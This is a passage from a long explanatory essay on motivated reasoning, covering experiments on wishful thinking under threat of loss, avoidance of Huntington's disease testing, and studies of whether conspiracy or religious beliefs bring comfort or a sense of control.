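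Studies that follow people over time would help show whether changes in thinking come before changes in belief. In 2022, Yelbuz and colleagues knew of no such study of conspiracy theories. They knew of only six experiments that had tried to make people reflect and then measured their belief in conspiracy theories.

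## Testing whether a wish changes a belief

Correlations can show who holds unsupported beliefs, but not whether anyone holds them for comfort. People's refusal to accept unwelcome evidence doesn't settle the question either, because they may simply be trusting what they already had reason to believe. This is the standard objection to Kunda's research.

### Disagreeing without any wishes

Suppose Nadia and Piotr read about a trial that found no benefit from a herbal remedy for migraine. Neither gets migraines or sells herbs, and neither minds whether the remedy works. Because of what they had read before, Nadia thought there was a 90% chance that it worked, and Piotr thought 10%. Both think that 80% of trials are sound and always give the right answer, and that the rest are flawed and no better than a coin toss.

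How much should they now trust it? Bayes' rule gives the answer, with the upright bar meaning "given":

P(sound | no benefit) = P(sound) × P(no benefit | sound) / P(no benefit)

Nadia is 90% sure that the remedy works, so she expects a sound trial to find no benefit only 10% of the time. She expects a flawed trial to find no benefit 50% of the time. For her, the chance that this trial is sound is 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 44%. The same calculation gives 88% for Piotr.

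| | Nadia | Piotr |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the remedy works, before reading | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the remedy works, after reading | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that the trial is sound, before reading | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the trial is sound, after reading | 44% | 88% |

Nadia and Piotr both reasoned flawlessly from the same report, yet Nadia now doubts a trial that Piotr finds convincing. If she had suffered from migraines, an onlooker would probably have attributed her doubts to hope.

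A wish can also look exactly like an earlier belief. Say that Jonas does get migraines. Without any hope he would put the remedy's chances at 50%, but hope multiplies his odds by nine, whatever he reads. He will say 90% before the trial and 50% after it, just as Nadia does. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* proves more generally that, under a natural way of modelling belief, for every person with a directional goal there could be another with no such goal who starts with different beliefs and ends up believing the same things whatever the evidence. Researchers therefore can't detect motivated reasoning by comparing how two political camps respond to a report, even if they follow both camps over time. They also can't rule it out by showing that people's answers fit Bayes' rule.

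### What would count as proof

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews three mental steps at which a wish might affect a belief. People might search for agreeable information, recall it more easily, or scrutinise it less than disagreeable information.

The information people seek and remember is a poor test of whether a wish changes a belief. On average, people prefer to read things that agree with them and remember them slightly better, but the results vary a lot between studies. It is also unclear what a wish should lead people to do. A politician's admirer might forget a scandal because it is unpleasant, or remember it because he has prepared an excuse. If both count as motivated reasoning, hardly any result could count against it.

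Hutmacher and colleagues think the clearest cases of a wish changing a belief involve scrutiny. A wish could change how people reason. For example, they might compare a politician they dislike with an ideal one, but a politician they like with the others in parliament. Or it could change how much they reason, so that they accept welcome news quickly but scrutinize unwelcome news. In the second case, people would think hardest when they are most biased.

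But Nadia also became more critical of the trial without wishing for any particular result, so researchers have to measure wishes and beliefs separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 attempt by Celniker and Ditto, who asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of a made-up study of the policy, some without knowing its findings. Both wishes and beliefs contributed to biased ratings. This is better evidence than most, but someone may believe that a policy works because she wants it to, and then part of the wish's effect will look like an effect of belief.

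A stronger test would change the wish itself. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual designs often can't show that a wish caused the bias. Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree researchers need to manipulate the wish experimentally, but that at the time of writing nobody had done so cleanly in research on party loyalty. It is hard to see how researchers could randomly assign people to a political party.

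Even proof that a wish influenced a belief wouldn't settle whether the person was irrational. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two standards of rationality. By one, Nadia is right to be suspicious of a trial that contradicts what she has good reason to believe, while by the other she should judge its methods without regard to its result. Experiments can show which standard people follow, but not which they should.

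*Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible* argues that a wish can work through Bayes' rule. When people adopt a goal, they have feelings that they treat as evidence for the conclusion they want, so two groups with identical beliefs and opposing goals can reach opposite conclusions by correct calculation. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, found that the results of the first three experiments held up when they put back participants who had failed attention checks, but they couldn't fully reproduce the later results from the files available. If the argument is right, people can be both Bayesian and wishful, so it is more useful to ask whether they would have believed something else if they had wanted something else, which an experiment can answer.

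### Stripes and electric shocks

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, created the wish themselves in five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people came individually to an Amsterdam laboratory and tried electric shocks until they settled on a strength they rated 7 to 9 on a pain scale from 0 to 10. A patch of stripes then flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and participants said whether it leaned left or right and how sure they were.

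Before each flash, participants learned which direction was dangerous. If it was left, they had a one in three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds when the stripes leaned left, and were safe when the stripes leaned right. Their answers didn't affect the shocks, but accurate answers could win them money. Someone who cared only about money would therefore report what she saw, while someone who dreaded the shock would also have a reason to hope she had seen the harmless pattern. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones.

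Few participants are likely to have had strong prior views about stripes, and a habit of answering "left" could not produce this gap either, because the dangerous direction kept changing. Suppose a participant recognises 90% of left-leaning patches and 60% of right-leaning ones. If each direction is dangerous half the time, she will be right about 75% of the threatening patterns and 75% of the harmless ones. The two figures can differ only if her answers also depend on which direction is dangerous.

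A threat might also change how people look at the patterns, so that they miss more dangerous ones but raise fewer false alarms. A person without wishes would allow for this when judging what she had seen. Since half the patterns were dangerous, her estimates of the chance that she had just seen a dangerous one would average 50%. The participants' estimates averaged 48.6%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

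The other four experiments took place online, with money instead of shocks. In the third, participants saw eight patches in a row and judged which way the patches mostly leaned. In the fourth, they judged whether a picture of 100 dots contained more red or blue ones. The table shows how much more accurate people were on the harmless patterns.

| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Gap in percentage points |
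|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | One striped patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | One striped patch | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Eight striped patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Red and blue dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | One striped patch | Losing 50p | about 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | One striped patch | Not gaining 50p | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, people judged 78.1% of the harmless patterns correctly and 69.8% of the threatening ones. Guessing would have made them right half the time, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing. The gap varied so much between experiments that Engelmann and colleagues doubt its size can predict much outside the laboratory. The gap was small in the first experiment, perhaps because the invitation mentioned electric shocks, which would have put off the people who feared them most.

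In all four experiments, the bias was larger when the patterns were harder to read. With shocks, it was about 2.5 points for the easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. This also counts against the idea that fear merely flustered people, because fear should disrupt judgment most when a person can clearly see that a pattern is dangerous, and the bias was smallest for those patterns. In two of the experiments, participants also did some trials in which they couldn't lose anything. Their accuracy on these trials was between their accuracy on harmless and threatening patterns, as expected if the threat pushed their answers in one direction instead of making them less accurate overall.

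Some participants might have felt, superstitiously, that answering "harmless" would prevent the loss. When asked at the end, 81% correctly said that their answers had not affected their losses. Their average bias was 8.3 points, compared with 9.7 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results also suggest that wishes can bias reasoning even when they don't touch on a person's sense of who she is, a possibility Hutmacher and colleagues leave open, since hardly anyone's identity depends on which way some stripes lean. But the participants held these beliefs for only a few seconds, alone, about something they had glimpsed. People hold beliefs about astrology or conspiracies for years and discuss them with friends, and the experiments can't show how much comfort contributes to those beliefs.

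### A model and its failures

Engelmann and colleagues first modelled wishful thinking as a trade-off. A person's eyes give her an honest probability p that the stripes lean right, and she ends up believing p̂ instead. If right is the dangerous direction, a lower p̂ means less dread. But it also means a smaller chance of winning the prize for accuracy, and some mental strain from believing something that she didn't quite see. She chooses the p̂ that makes this as large as possible:

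−½M(p − p̂)² − σqZp̂ − λ(p − p̂)²

The three terms are the lost prize money, the dread and the strain. Setting the slope to zero gives p − p̂ = σqZ / (M + 2λ). When left is the dangerous direction, her belief shifts by the same amount the other way, so the total gap is twice as large:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

- W is wishful thinking, the gap between her confidence in the right answer when it is harmless and when it is threatening.
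- σ is how much dread of the future matters to her.
- q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, here one third.
- Z is how bad the shock would be.
- M is the prize for accuracy.
- λ is how hard it is to believe something other than what she saw. It is higher when the pattern is clear.

As an invented example, suppose σ is 0.5, λ is 12, the shock is as bad as losing €6, and the prize is €1. Then W = 2 × 0.5 × ⅓ × 6 / (1 + 24) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. If she would be 70% sure of the right answer without wishful thinking, she is 66% sure when that answer is threatening and 74% sure when it is harmless.

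| Change | Predicted bias in the example | What happened in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern harder to read (λ falls from 12 to 6) | Rises from 8 to 15 points | Bias rose in all of the first four |
| Bigger prize (M rises from €1 to €20) | Falls from 8 to 4.5 points | No reliable change overall |
| Worse threat (Z doubles) | Rises from 8 to 16 points | No reliable change |

The model correctly predicted that people would show a bias and that ambiguity would increase it, but it was wrong about the effect of prizes and probably about the effect of the threat's size. In the second experiment, raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 increased the bias by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. This is slightly weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because Z is how bad a loss feels, and £5 may not feel fifty times as bad as 10p. Participants' reported anxiety rose only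 from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale.

The failure over prizes is harder to explain away. In the second experiment, the bias was 16.6 points when a right answer could win 10p and 17.0 when it could win £8. In the third, raising the prize from 5p to £10 made almost no difference, and the estimate is precise enough to make it unlikely that the bigger prize halved the bias. Participants did care about the money, since they took longer over their answers and said they concentrated more when the prize was bigger.

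### When trying harder helps

A participant who has glimpsed stripes for 150 milliseconds can't get better evidence by concentrating afterwards. In the fourth experiment, however, participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Just over half said afterwards that they never counted, 38% that they sometimes did, and 9% that they always did. Those who always counted took 14.4 seconds on average and got 88% of the answers right, with no reliable bias. Those who never counted took 3.1 seconds and got 73% right.

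The £10 prize reduced the bias among people who sometimes counted. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because it comes from one subgroup whose members chose whether to count, and the prize did not reliably reduce the bias across all participants. But it fits the finding that clearer patterns produced less wishful thinking, and people who reported concentrating more also tended to be less biased.

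To explain all this, Engelmann and colleagues propose a second model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by how ambiguous the evidence is, and not at all beyond it. Prizes then help only if they lead people to get better evidence. This limit resembles Kunda's view that people need a reasonable case for what they want to believe, although people who only glimpse stripes have little time to build one. If the second model is right, effort helps by turning up clearer evidence, as counting dots does, rather than by making people better at resisting a wish. A cancer patient who thinks harder about why the hospital hasn't called may learn nothing new.

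### Hoping for gains

Before these experiments, laboratory evidence for wishful thinking was weak. Engelmann and colleagues report that unpublished work by Guy Mayraz found it in 2011, but that a later attempt to replicate the result found pessimism instead. In 2019, Alexander Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. In 2021, Kai Barron found no sign that people give more weight to good news than to bad when judging their chances of winning money. A 2007 meta-analysis found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want, but it did not find that they assign those outcomes higher probabilities.

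Some psychologists have reported that people see what they want to see. In one well-known experiment, participants saw a figure that could be read as a B or a 13, and one reading would get them a nicer drink. But the figure had no correct reading, so the researchers couldn't pay people for accuracy. Participants may also have thought that their answer decided which drink they got.

Nearly all the earlier economic experiments had offered people something to gain. In their fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues tested whether this mattered by describing the same payments in two ways. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the others started with nothing and gained 50p each time. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to end up with £8. People facing losses showed the usual bias, about 14 points. Those facing gains were about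 5 points *less* accurate on the patterns that paid.

This reversal may have been insurance. Someone who says she didn't see a winning pattern might collect the prize for accuracy if she is right, which softens the disappointment. The reversal was small and unreliable among participants who said they liked taking risks, which supports this explanation. Insurance would have led people facing losses to report more losing patterns, so it can't explain their optimism and may have hidden some of it.

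Participants reported more anxiety about losses than gains (3.32 against 2.88 out of 5) and more excitement about gains than losses (3.65 against 2.55). Engelmann and colleagues conclude that negative emotions are an important cause of wishful thinking. That is plausible, but the experiment changed how the payments were described, so anxiety wasn't the only difference. Within the loss experiments, more anxious people were only slightly more biased, and that link was statistically borderline.

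### Some people more than others

Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some were consistently pessimistic. When Engelmann and colleagues split each person's trials into two halves, the bias in one half correlated about .5 with the bias in the other. People's skill at the tasks was only slightly more consistent. So some people seem more prone to wishful thinking than others, at least within a single session. The claim that comfort sways people who dislike thinking more than it sways others requires such differences, but it also requires that the people who dislike thinking have the larger bias.

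The .5 figure understates the whole measure's reliability, because each half contains only half the trials. A standard correction gives 2 × .5 / (1 + .5), or about .67. That is good enough for research on individual differences, but only in large samples. If wishful thinking and need for cognition truly correlated at −.20, and the need for cognition questionnaire had a reliability of .85, a researcher would expect to see only about −.15. Detecting a correlation that small nine times out of ten would take about 460 people.

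### Choosing not to know

If ambiguity leaves room for wishful thinking, people can protect a hopeful belief by not finding out more. Psychologists call this information avoidance. Offer and colleagues include in this anything people do to prevent or delay getting available but possibly unwanted information, such as missing an appointment or not returning for a test result. In their estimates for several diseases, reported by Healthcare in Europe, avoidance was most common for Alzheimer's disease (41%) and lower for HIV (32%) and cancer (29%), which doctors can treat.

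People may avoid information without wishing to believe anything in particular. The Max Planck Society's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* (2025) reports sixteen factors behind such avoidance, mainly feeling overwhelmed, fear of stigma, doubts about one's ability to cope, and distrust of the medical system. In *Dealing With the COVID-19 Infodemic*, a survey of about 1,060 people, being distressed by information about the pandemic was the best predictor of avoiding it, followed by low trust in the sources people used. Oddly, among people who were alike in these respects, those with less general anxiety avoided slightly more. A person who turns off the news because it upsets her may still have accurate beliefs about the virus.

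### A test that few people want

Researchers can learn more when they know both what people are avoiding and what they believe, as they do with Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and kills people about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and everyone with the gene eventually gets the disease unless they die of something else first. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show for certain whether someone has the gene, at a laboratory cost of $200 to $300.

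Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined the study. Over ten years, about 7% took it, and only about 5% did so before noticing any symptoms. Roughly every nine months, participants said how likely they thought they were to have the gene, and an investigator examined them for signs of the disease but didn't tell them the result.

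The untested participants were far too optimistic. Those with few signs put their chance of having the gene at about 40% on average, not far below the true 50%. But as the true chance rose towards 100%, the average estimate rose only to a little over 50%. Even among people whose signs left the investigator at least 99% sure, 11% said there was no chance they had the gene.

People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as those who knew they didn't, and they made more major financial changes. Those who remained uncertain behaved almost exactly like people without the gene, even when their symptoms put their chance of having it above 90%, although this group showed some sign of retiring earlier.

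This optimism may be wishful thinking, but nobody assigned these people their wishes, and Engelmann and colleagues point out that the data can't show where the optimism came from. Someone with no wishes could also be too optimistic if she remembered the figure of 50% from childhood and didn't recognise a slight change in her gait as a symptom. Oster and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting the true chances for how often people with the gene notice their own symptoms. They also found that leaving out everyone who answered exactly 50% changed the results little. The disease can impair thinking too, but people with mild signs were also slow to revise their estimates.

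To explain why so few people took the test, Oster and colleagues used a model in which people get pleasure from expecting a good future. Let being healthy be worth 1, being ill but prepared 0, and being ill and unprepared −Ω. Let δ be how much the pleasure of expecting good health counts compared with having it. A person who doesn't take the test can believe that she is healthy and enjoy the full δ, but if she is ill, she will be unprepared. A person who takes the test gives up this freedom. If p is her true chance of having the gene and C is the cost of the test, then, as long as p isn't too high,

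value of the test = p(Ω − δ) − C

Suppose that Ω is 0.4, δ is 0.3 and C is 0.06. At a 50% risk, the test is worth 0.05 − 0.06, so she will refuse it. At 70%, it is worth 0.07 − 0.06, so she will take it. But if δ is 0.5, she will refuse the test at either level of risk even if C is 0, because losing hope would hurt her more than preparing would help. In the data, people did become more likely to take the test as their signs got worse. Growing older without symptoms is good news, but it didn't make people more eager to confirm it with a test.

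The model is related to the one that failed to predict the effect of prizes in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, so there is reason to doubt that people weigh the downsides of hope as neatly as it assumes. But they may have more time to do so over a decade than in the seconds after a flash of stripes. People could also have taken the later tests to confirm what they already suspected. Among participants who acknowledged having symptoms, 30% had taken the test.

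In this model, refusing the test isn't a mistake, since the person gains years of hope in exchange for being less prepared. Hicks and colleagues (2024), in *Information avoidance*, argue more generally that people are too quick to blame those who avoid information, because avoiding it often benefits them. Whether avoiding the test helps someone at risk of Huntington's disease depends largely on what she would have done with the result. She might have retired early and travelled, or spent her healthy years in dread.

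## Checking whether unsupported beliefs bring comfort

Someone at risk of Huntington's disease has an obvious reason to want to believe she doesn't have the gene. It is harder to see what anyone gains by believing that a secret group plans to rule the world, or that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer. Many unsupported beliefs are frightening. To show that people hold them for comfort, psychologists need to identify the comfort and find some sign that believers want it or get it.

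### What a frightening belief might offer

Psychologists have proposed that conspiracy theories may help people make sense of the world, feel safe and in control, and think well of themselves and their group (Albath et al., 2024). An epidemic with a culprit is easier to understand than one that began by accident, and it may seem easier to control because people can expose the culprit. *Motivation for aggressive religious radicalization* describes the view that people want order so badly that they will accept imaginary enemies to get it.

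The social benefits are less paradoxical. In *Reasons to Believe*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024) suggest that people can feel special if they think they know a secret, and that believing in another group's plot lets them see their own group as the innocent victim. Lonely people may also find company among fellow believers.

A belief could also relieve the fear of death. *The Relationship between the Need for Closure and Coronavirus Fear* suggests that conspiracy theories about COVID-19 helped people to deny the danger. But this depends on the theory, because someone who thought the virus was a hoax had no reason to fear dying of it, while someone who thought it was a biological weapon had more to fear than people who didn't believe this. Researchers who combine belief in both theories into one score may therefore be mixing a comforting belief with an alarming one.

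### Losing control and seeing patterns

The benefit psychologists have tested most is a sense of control. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reports six experiments on whether people who feel they lack control see patterns that aren't there. In one, 36 people tried to identify concepts, and some received random feedback on their answers. Everyone then looked at grainy pictures, 12 of which contained no object. Those who had received random feedback saw objects in an average of 5.2 of those 12, compared with 3.5 for the others.

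In another experiment, 25 people described a threatening event that they either had or hadn't controlled. They then read ambiguous stories and rated how likely people were to have secretly coordinated to bring about the outcome. Those who had recalled a lack of control gave higher ratings (4.42 against 3.50). Both groups had recalled something threatening, so fear alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

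The best evidence for a motive comes from the last experiment, with 50 people. Some participants recalled a lack of control and then answered questions about a value important to them, which tends to make people feel better about themselves. They suspected conspiracies no more than people who hadn't recalled anything (4.18 against 4.20). Participants who recalled a lack of control but answered questions about an unimportant value suspected more (4.76). Thinking about one's values provides no information about the stories, so it is hard to see why it would reduce suspicion unless the suspicion was meeting some need.

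These experiments were small, with no more than about 50 participants each, and the p-values for the main comparisons between groups all lay between .02 and .09. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold of .05, its p-value should be below .01 more than half the time. A run of results this close to the threshold suggests that the true effects were smaller than they looked, or absent.

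Later attempts to show that threatening people's sense of control increases unsupported beliefs have mostly failed. *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) reports seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy theories, paranormal beliefs and seeing agents where there are none. The threats affected none of these. The researchers also reanalysed the earlier literature and found strong signs that journals had favoured positive results.

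Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, recruited about 1,900 people online for six more experiments. In the first, some participants wrote about an event they couldn't control and others about last night's dinner. Writing about the uncontrollable event lowered people's sense of control over their lives, but they believed slightly less in conspiracies than the dinner group (3.66 against 3.99 on a seven-point scale), a difference that could be due to chance.

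Perhaps only some conspiracy theories restore a sense of control, so in their fifth experiment Stojanov and colleagues compared theories about control, such as one in which Russia started the American hippie movement to weaken the United States, with others, such as one about a secret alien base in Antarctica. In the sixth, they tested whether people turn to conspiracy theories when they can't rely on the government. Some participants read about the botched response to Hurricane Katrina, and others read about the competent response to Hurricane Irma. Neither the type of theory nor the account of the hurricane response made a detectable difference.

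When Stojanov and colleagues combined five of their experiments, losing control changed conspiracy belief by −0.03 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.20 to 0.13. But in Whitson and Galinsky's experiment with 25 people, the difference was about 0.9 standard deviations. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020), a wider meta-analysis, also found an average effect close to zero (−0.05), although studies that measured belief in specific theories were more likely to find an effect.

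A real loss of control may still have an effect, since writing a few lines about an old misfortune is a much weaker experience than losing one's home. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022), in *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, found that tornado victims came to believe more in conspiracies about the weather, and that changes in their sense of control predicted changes in these beliefs. This suggests that losing control plays a part, but tornado victims also have new reasons to read about the weather, which might itself have changed their beliefs.

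There is also some evidence that feeling in control can reduce suspicion. Van Prooijen and Acker (2015), in *The influence of control on belief in conspiracy theories*, found that people reminded of being in control believed less in conspiracies than people in a neutral group. However, as Stojanov and colleagues point out, the questions concerned things like city council bribery in the building of an Amsterdam metro line, and suspecting that is quite different from believing in a secret world government.

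All these experiments test whether people who lack control believe more, but hardly any test whether believing makes them feel more in control. *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* tested this with belief in the supposed ability to sense the future. Among participants whose sense of control the researchers had lowered, those led to think that precognition was possible felt more in control (5.76) than those led to think it was impossible (5.19) or told neither (5.21). Participants who already felt in control did not benefit. This is what one would expect if the belief were comforting, and it makes sense that foreseeing the future would feel more useful than knowing about a plot. But the experiment divided about 130 people into six groups, and the crucial p-value was .036, so it has the same weakness as Whitson and Galinsky's work.

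### Comparing the motives

Biddlestone and colleagues looked at all the proposed motives together in a meta-analysis of 971 results from 279 studies with 137,406 participants. They sorted the motives into three classes. Some studies measured more than one class, so the study counts below add up to more than 279.

| Motive | Examples of what the studies measured | Studies | Average correlation with conspiracy belief |
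|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (to know and be certain) | Need for closure, trust in intuition, reasoning ability | 114 | .14 |
| Existential (to be safe and in control) | Anxiety, powerlessness, feeling threatened by other groups | 121 | .16 |
| Social (to be valued) | Narcissism, exclusion by others, defending one's group's image | 100 | .16 |

These links are small and similar in strength. If two people are picked at random, the one with the stronger existential motive will be the stronger believer about 55% of the time. The results varied considerably between studies.

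More importantly, some of what the studies measured, such as vocabulary and numeracy, is better described as ability than as motive. People who score poorly on these measures don't necessarily have different wants from better reasoners. Biddlestone and colleagues count such abilities as epistemic because people who lack them may be frustrated in their search for knowledge, but they may also just be worse at spotting a bad argument. So we can't tell from the figure of .14 how much the wish for certainty contributes.

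The existential class includes the perception that other people are dangerous. An earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of .39 between seeing the world as dangerous and believing in conspiracies, which is high for this field. But the two questions partly measure the same belief, since someone who thinks powerful people are secretly plotting against the public will naturally say that the world is dangerous.

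A sense of threat may also be well founded. CREST's *Meta-Analysis of Psychological, Cognitive and Personality Correlates*, from a British centre for research on security threats, found that perceived discrimination had the strongest link with conspiracy belief of all the factors examined, while anxiety and the need for control were only weakly linked to it. People whom officials have treated unfairly have some reason to distrust them. Their suspicion may go too far, but it may have nothing to do with comfort.

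Biddlestone and colleagues found weaker effects in experiments than in correlational studies, though still stronger than chance would explain. Together with the results on lost control, this suggests that uncertainty or exclusion may make people slightly more inclined to believe conspiracy theories, and that much of the correlation has other causes.

### Anxiety before and after

People who say that conspiracy theories are a response to anxiety may mean that anxious people believe them more, that people believe them in order to feel better, or that believing them does make people feel better. Researchers often shift between these claims, but each can be true without the others.

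A hypothetical woman, Renate, has been anxious since childhood, and her parents taught her to distrust doctors. She adds to the correlation between anxiety and conspiracy belief even if her anxiety never affected what she believes. If she instead becomes more suspicious whenever she has a bad month, her anxiety does affect her beliefs, but she may not be looking for comfort. *Motivation for aggressive religious radicalization* mentions another explanation, that anxious people watch for danger and so notice more sinister possibilities. And if Renate does turn to conspiracy theories for relief, they may still make her feel worse.

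There is good evidence that anxious people are more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Fox, Williams and Hill, in *Do stress, depression, and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories?*, cite two meta-analyses that found average correlations of .16 and .19 between anxiety and belief. To find out which comes first, they surveyed 970 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand monthly, up to seven times, starting in October 2022. They asked about 11 theories, such as the claim that the trails behind aeroplanes are toxic chemicals.

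Fox and colleagues compared each person with their own average. For example, they tested whether someone who was more anxious than usual in November believed more than usual in December, and whether someone who believed more than usual in November was more or less anxious in December. This method removes the effect of anything that stays the same about a person, such as their upbringing, but not the effect of things that change, such as losing a job.

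The results supported one of the 15 predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People who were more anxious than usual believed very slightly more a month later (p = .042). This result disappeared under a more cautious calculation, and with 15 tests one would expect something like it by chance. Depression, stress and stressful events did not reliably predict later belief.

Fox and colleagues also tested a refinement from *An Existential Threat Model of Conspiracy Theories*, which proposes that distress leads to conspiracy theories only under certain conditions, particularly when people have a hostile group in mind. If so, stress should have made people who saw the Chinese government as a threat more likely to believe that China released COVID-19 as a weapon. The estimated effect was practically zero both for them and for people who didn't see the government as a threat.

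Believing did not make people feel better either. The estimated effects of belief in the 11 theories on later depression, stress and anxiety were all in the direction of slightly more distress. None was reliably different from zero, but they were consistent with, at most, a tiny amount of relief.

Fox and colleagues regard an earlier pair of studies, which followed 405 people for about two months and 1,012 for about a year, as particularly rigorous. A rise in anxiety or in the feeling of being in danger did not lead to more conspiracy belief in either study. In the shorter study, people whose conspiracy beliefs had grown were more anxious and felt more threatened at the next survey. In the longer one, which left about four months between surveys, they showed no difference in either. *All you'll feel is doom and gloom* (2025), which also followed people over time, links conspiracy beliefs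 with gloomier views of the economy.

These studies can show only what happens when people's beliefs change, and the beliefs don't change much. According to Albath and colleagues, stable differences between people accounted for 75 to 80% of the variation in conspiracy belief in the earlier pair of studies. If someone found relief in a conspiracy theory ten years ago and has believed it ever since, a six-month survey would miss that relief.

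### A case where believers were more content

Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?*, argue that other studies missed a benefit of these beliefs because hardship both makes people miserable and leads them to believe conspiracy theories. A believer might therefore be unhappier than her neighbours but happier than she would be without the belief.

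Granados Samayoa and colleagues first surveyed 441 Americans in June 2020. Belief in two conspiracy theories about COVID-19 was almost unrelated to stress (−.06). After they adjusted for how badly the pandemic had hurt people's finances and their general tendency to believe in conspiracies, each additional standard deviation of belief in the COVID-19 theories was associated with 0.24 standard deviations less stress. In a second study, of 712 people in Britain, those who believed more in April 2020 were slightly more content that July (0.14 standard deviations), though no less anxious or depressed. The difference in contentment had disappeared by the following spring.

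The adjusted result is hard to interpret. In the American survey, belief in the COVID-19 theories correlated at .71 with the general tendency, so the adjustment in effect picks out people who believed the COVID-19 theories more strongly than their usual suspicion would predict, and these people may be unusual. The British analysis also didn't adjust for how content people were to begin with, and cheerful people may have found it easier to think the virus harmless.

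One of the two claims in the British study was that the coronavirus was no more dangerous than flu. In the spring of 2020, believing this would have comforted almost anyone, even someone who suspected no conspiracy. The other claim, that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, was less reassuring, yet the results were similar for each claim on its own. So having an explanation in a crisis may bring a small, temporary benefit. Establishing that would take an experiment, and it would be hard to justify persuading people of a conspiracy theory to test whether it makes them feel better.

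### God as a source of control

Religious belief is more likely than belief in conspiracy theories to bring comfort, at least where a religion promises a benevolent God and a life after death. A believer can feel that someone is in charge without having to see that someone as an enemy. Stojanov and colleagues argue that people prefer sources of control that are kind and socially respectable, which would make conspiracy theories a last resort for anyone who can rely on God, science or a competent government.

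They cite an experiment in which the psychologist Aaron Kay and his colleagues threatened people's sense of control and then asked about their belief in God. Belief rose when the researchers described God as controlling events, but not when they described God as a creator. That would make sense if people wanted reassurance, because a God who made the world and then left it alone would offer little help with future events. But this finding has not held up well either. In 2018 Suzanne Hoogeveen and her colleagues, including Kay, repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found no increase in belief.

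The promise of heaven may well console people, but that doesn't show that they believe in heaven because it consoles them. A child whose parents tell her that her grandmother is in heaven may find this comforting, but she would probably also have believed them if they had told her something unpleasant, and many religions teach children about hell.

### Approving of beliefs held for comfort

Researchers looking for this comfort have so far assumed that people would be embarrassed to be caught believing something because it is comforting. Kunda argues that people who believe what they want to believe need to think they have been objective. In the doctoral dissertation *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) questioned this by asking people directly whether it is all right for goals other than accuracy to influence what they believe about facts.

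Many people said they approved of letting emotional, social and especially moral goals guide their beliefs, alongside the wish to be accurate. Their behaviour matched their answers, in that people who approved of emotional and social influences showed a self-serving bias and people who disapproved did not.

This counts against the idea that wishful thinking always depends on self-deception. If everyone wanted to be objective and only failed to notice their own bias, people who disapproved of bias should have shown it too. It also suggests that a questionnaire can identify some of the people who believe for comfort, because they will admit to it. They seem similar to people who place little value on rationality.

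People can approve of comforting beliefs in general without recognising that they hold one. A woman may say that people are entitled to believe whatever helps them through a bereavement, yet be convinced that her own belief in ghosts rests on excellent evidence. The results also do not show that approval causes the bias. The bias may come first, if people notice that they believe what suits them and then decide that there is nothing wrong with it.

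In four other studies, Jettinghoff found that people counted an anecdote or a single non-expert's opinion as evidence if it supported what they wanted to believe. This is harder to explain by prior beliefs than the usual finding that people criticise unwelcome research. Nadia's earlier beliefs justified her doubts about the migraine trial, but they wouldn't have justified treating a neighbour's recovery as proof.

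In two final experiments, Jettinghoff gave people a moral reason to want a particular conclusion. Even those who said that beliefs should rest only on evidence were then more willing to accept an anecdote as evidence if it supported that conclusion. Emotional comfort had not swayed such people in the earlier studies, but a moral motive apparently did, and they may well have thought they were being objective.

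## Testing whether people who think more are less swayed by their wishes

The claim that people who dislike thinking are more easily swayed by comfort assumes that thinking helps people resist their wishes. Kunda suspected in 1990 that it might do the opposite, because people who think more thoroughly can find more reasons for what they already want to believe. A third possibility is that good thinkers make fewer mistakes but are swayed by their wishes as much as anyone else.

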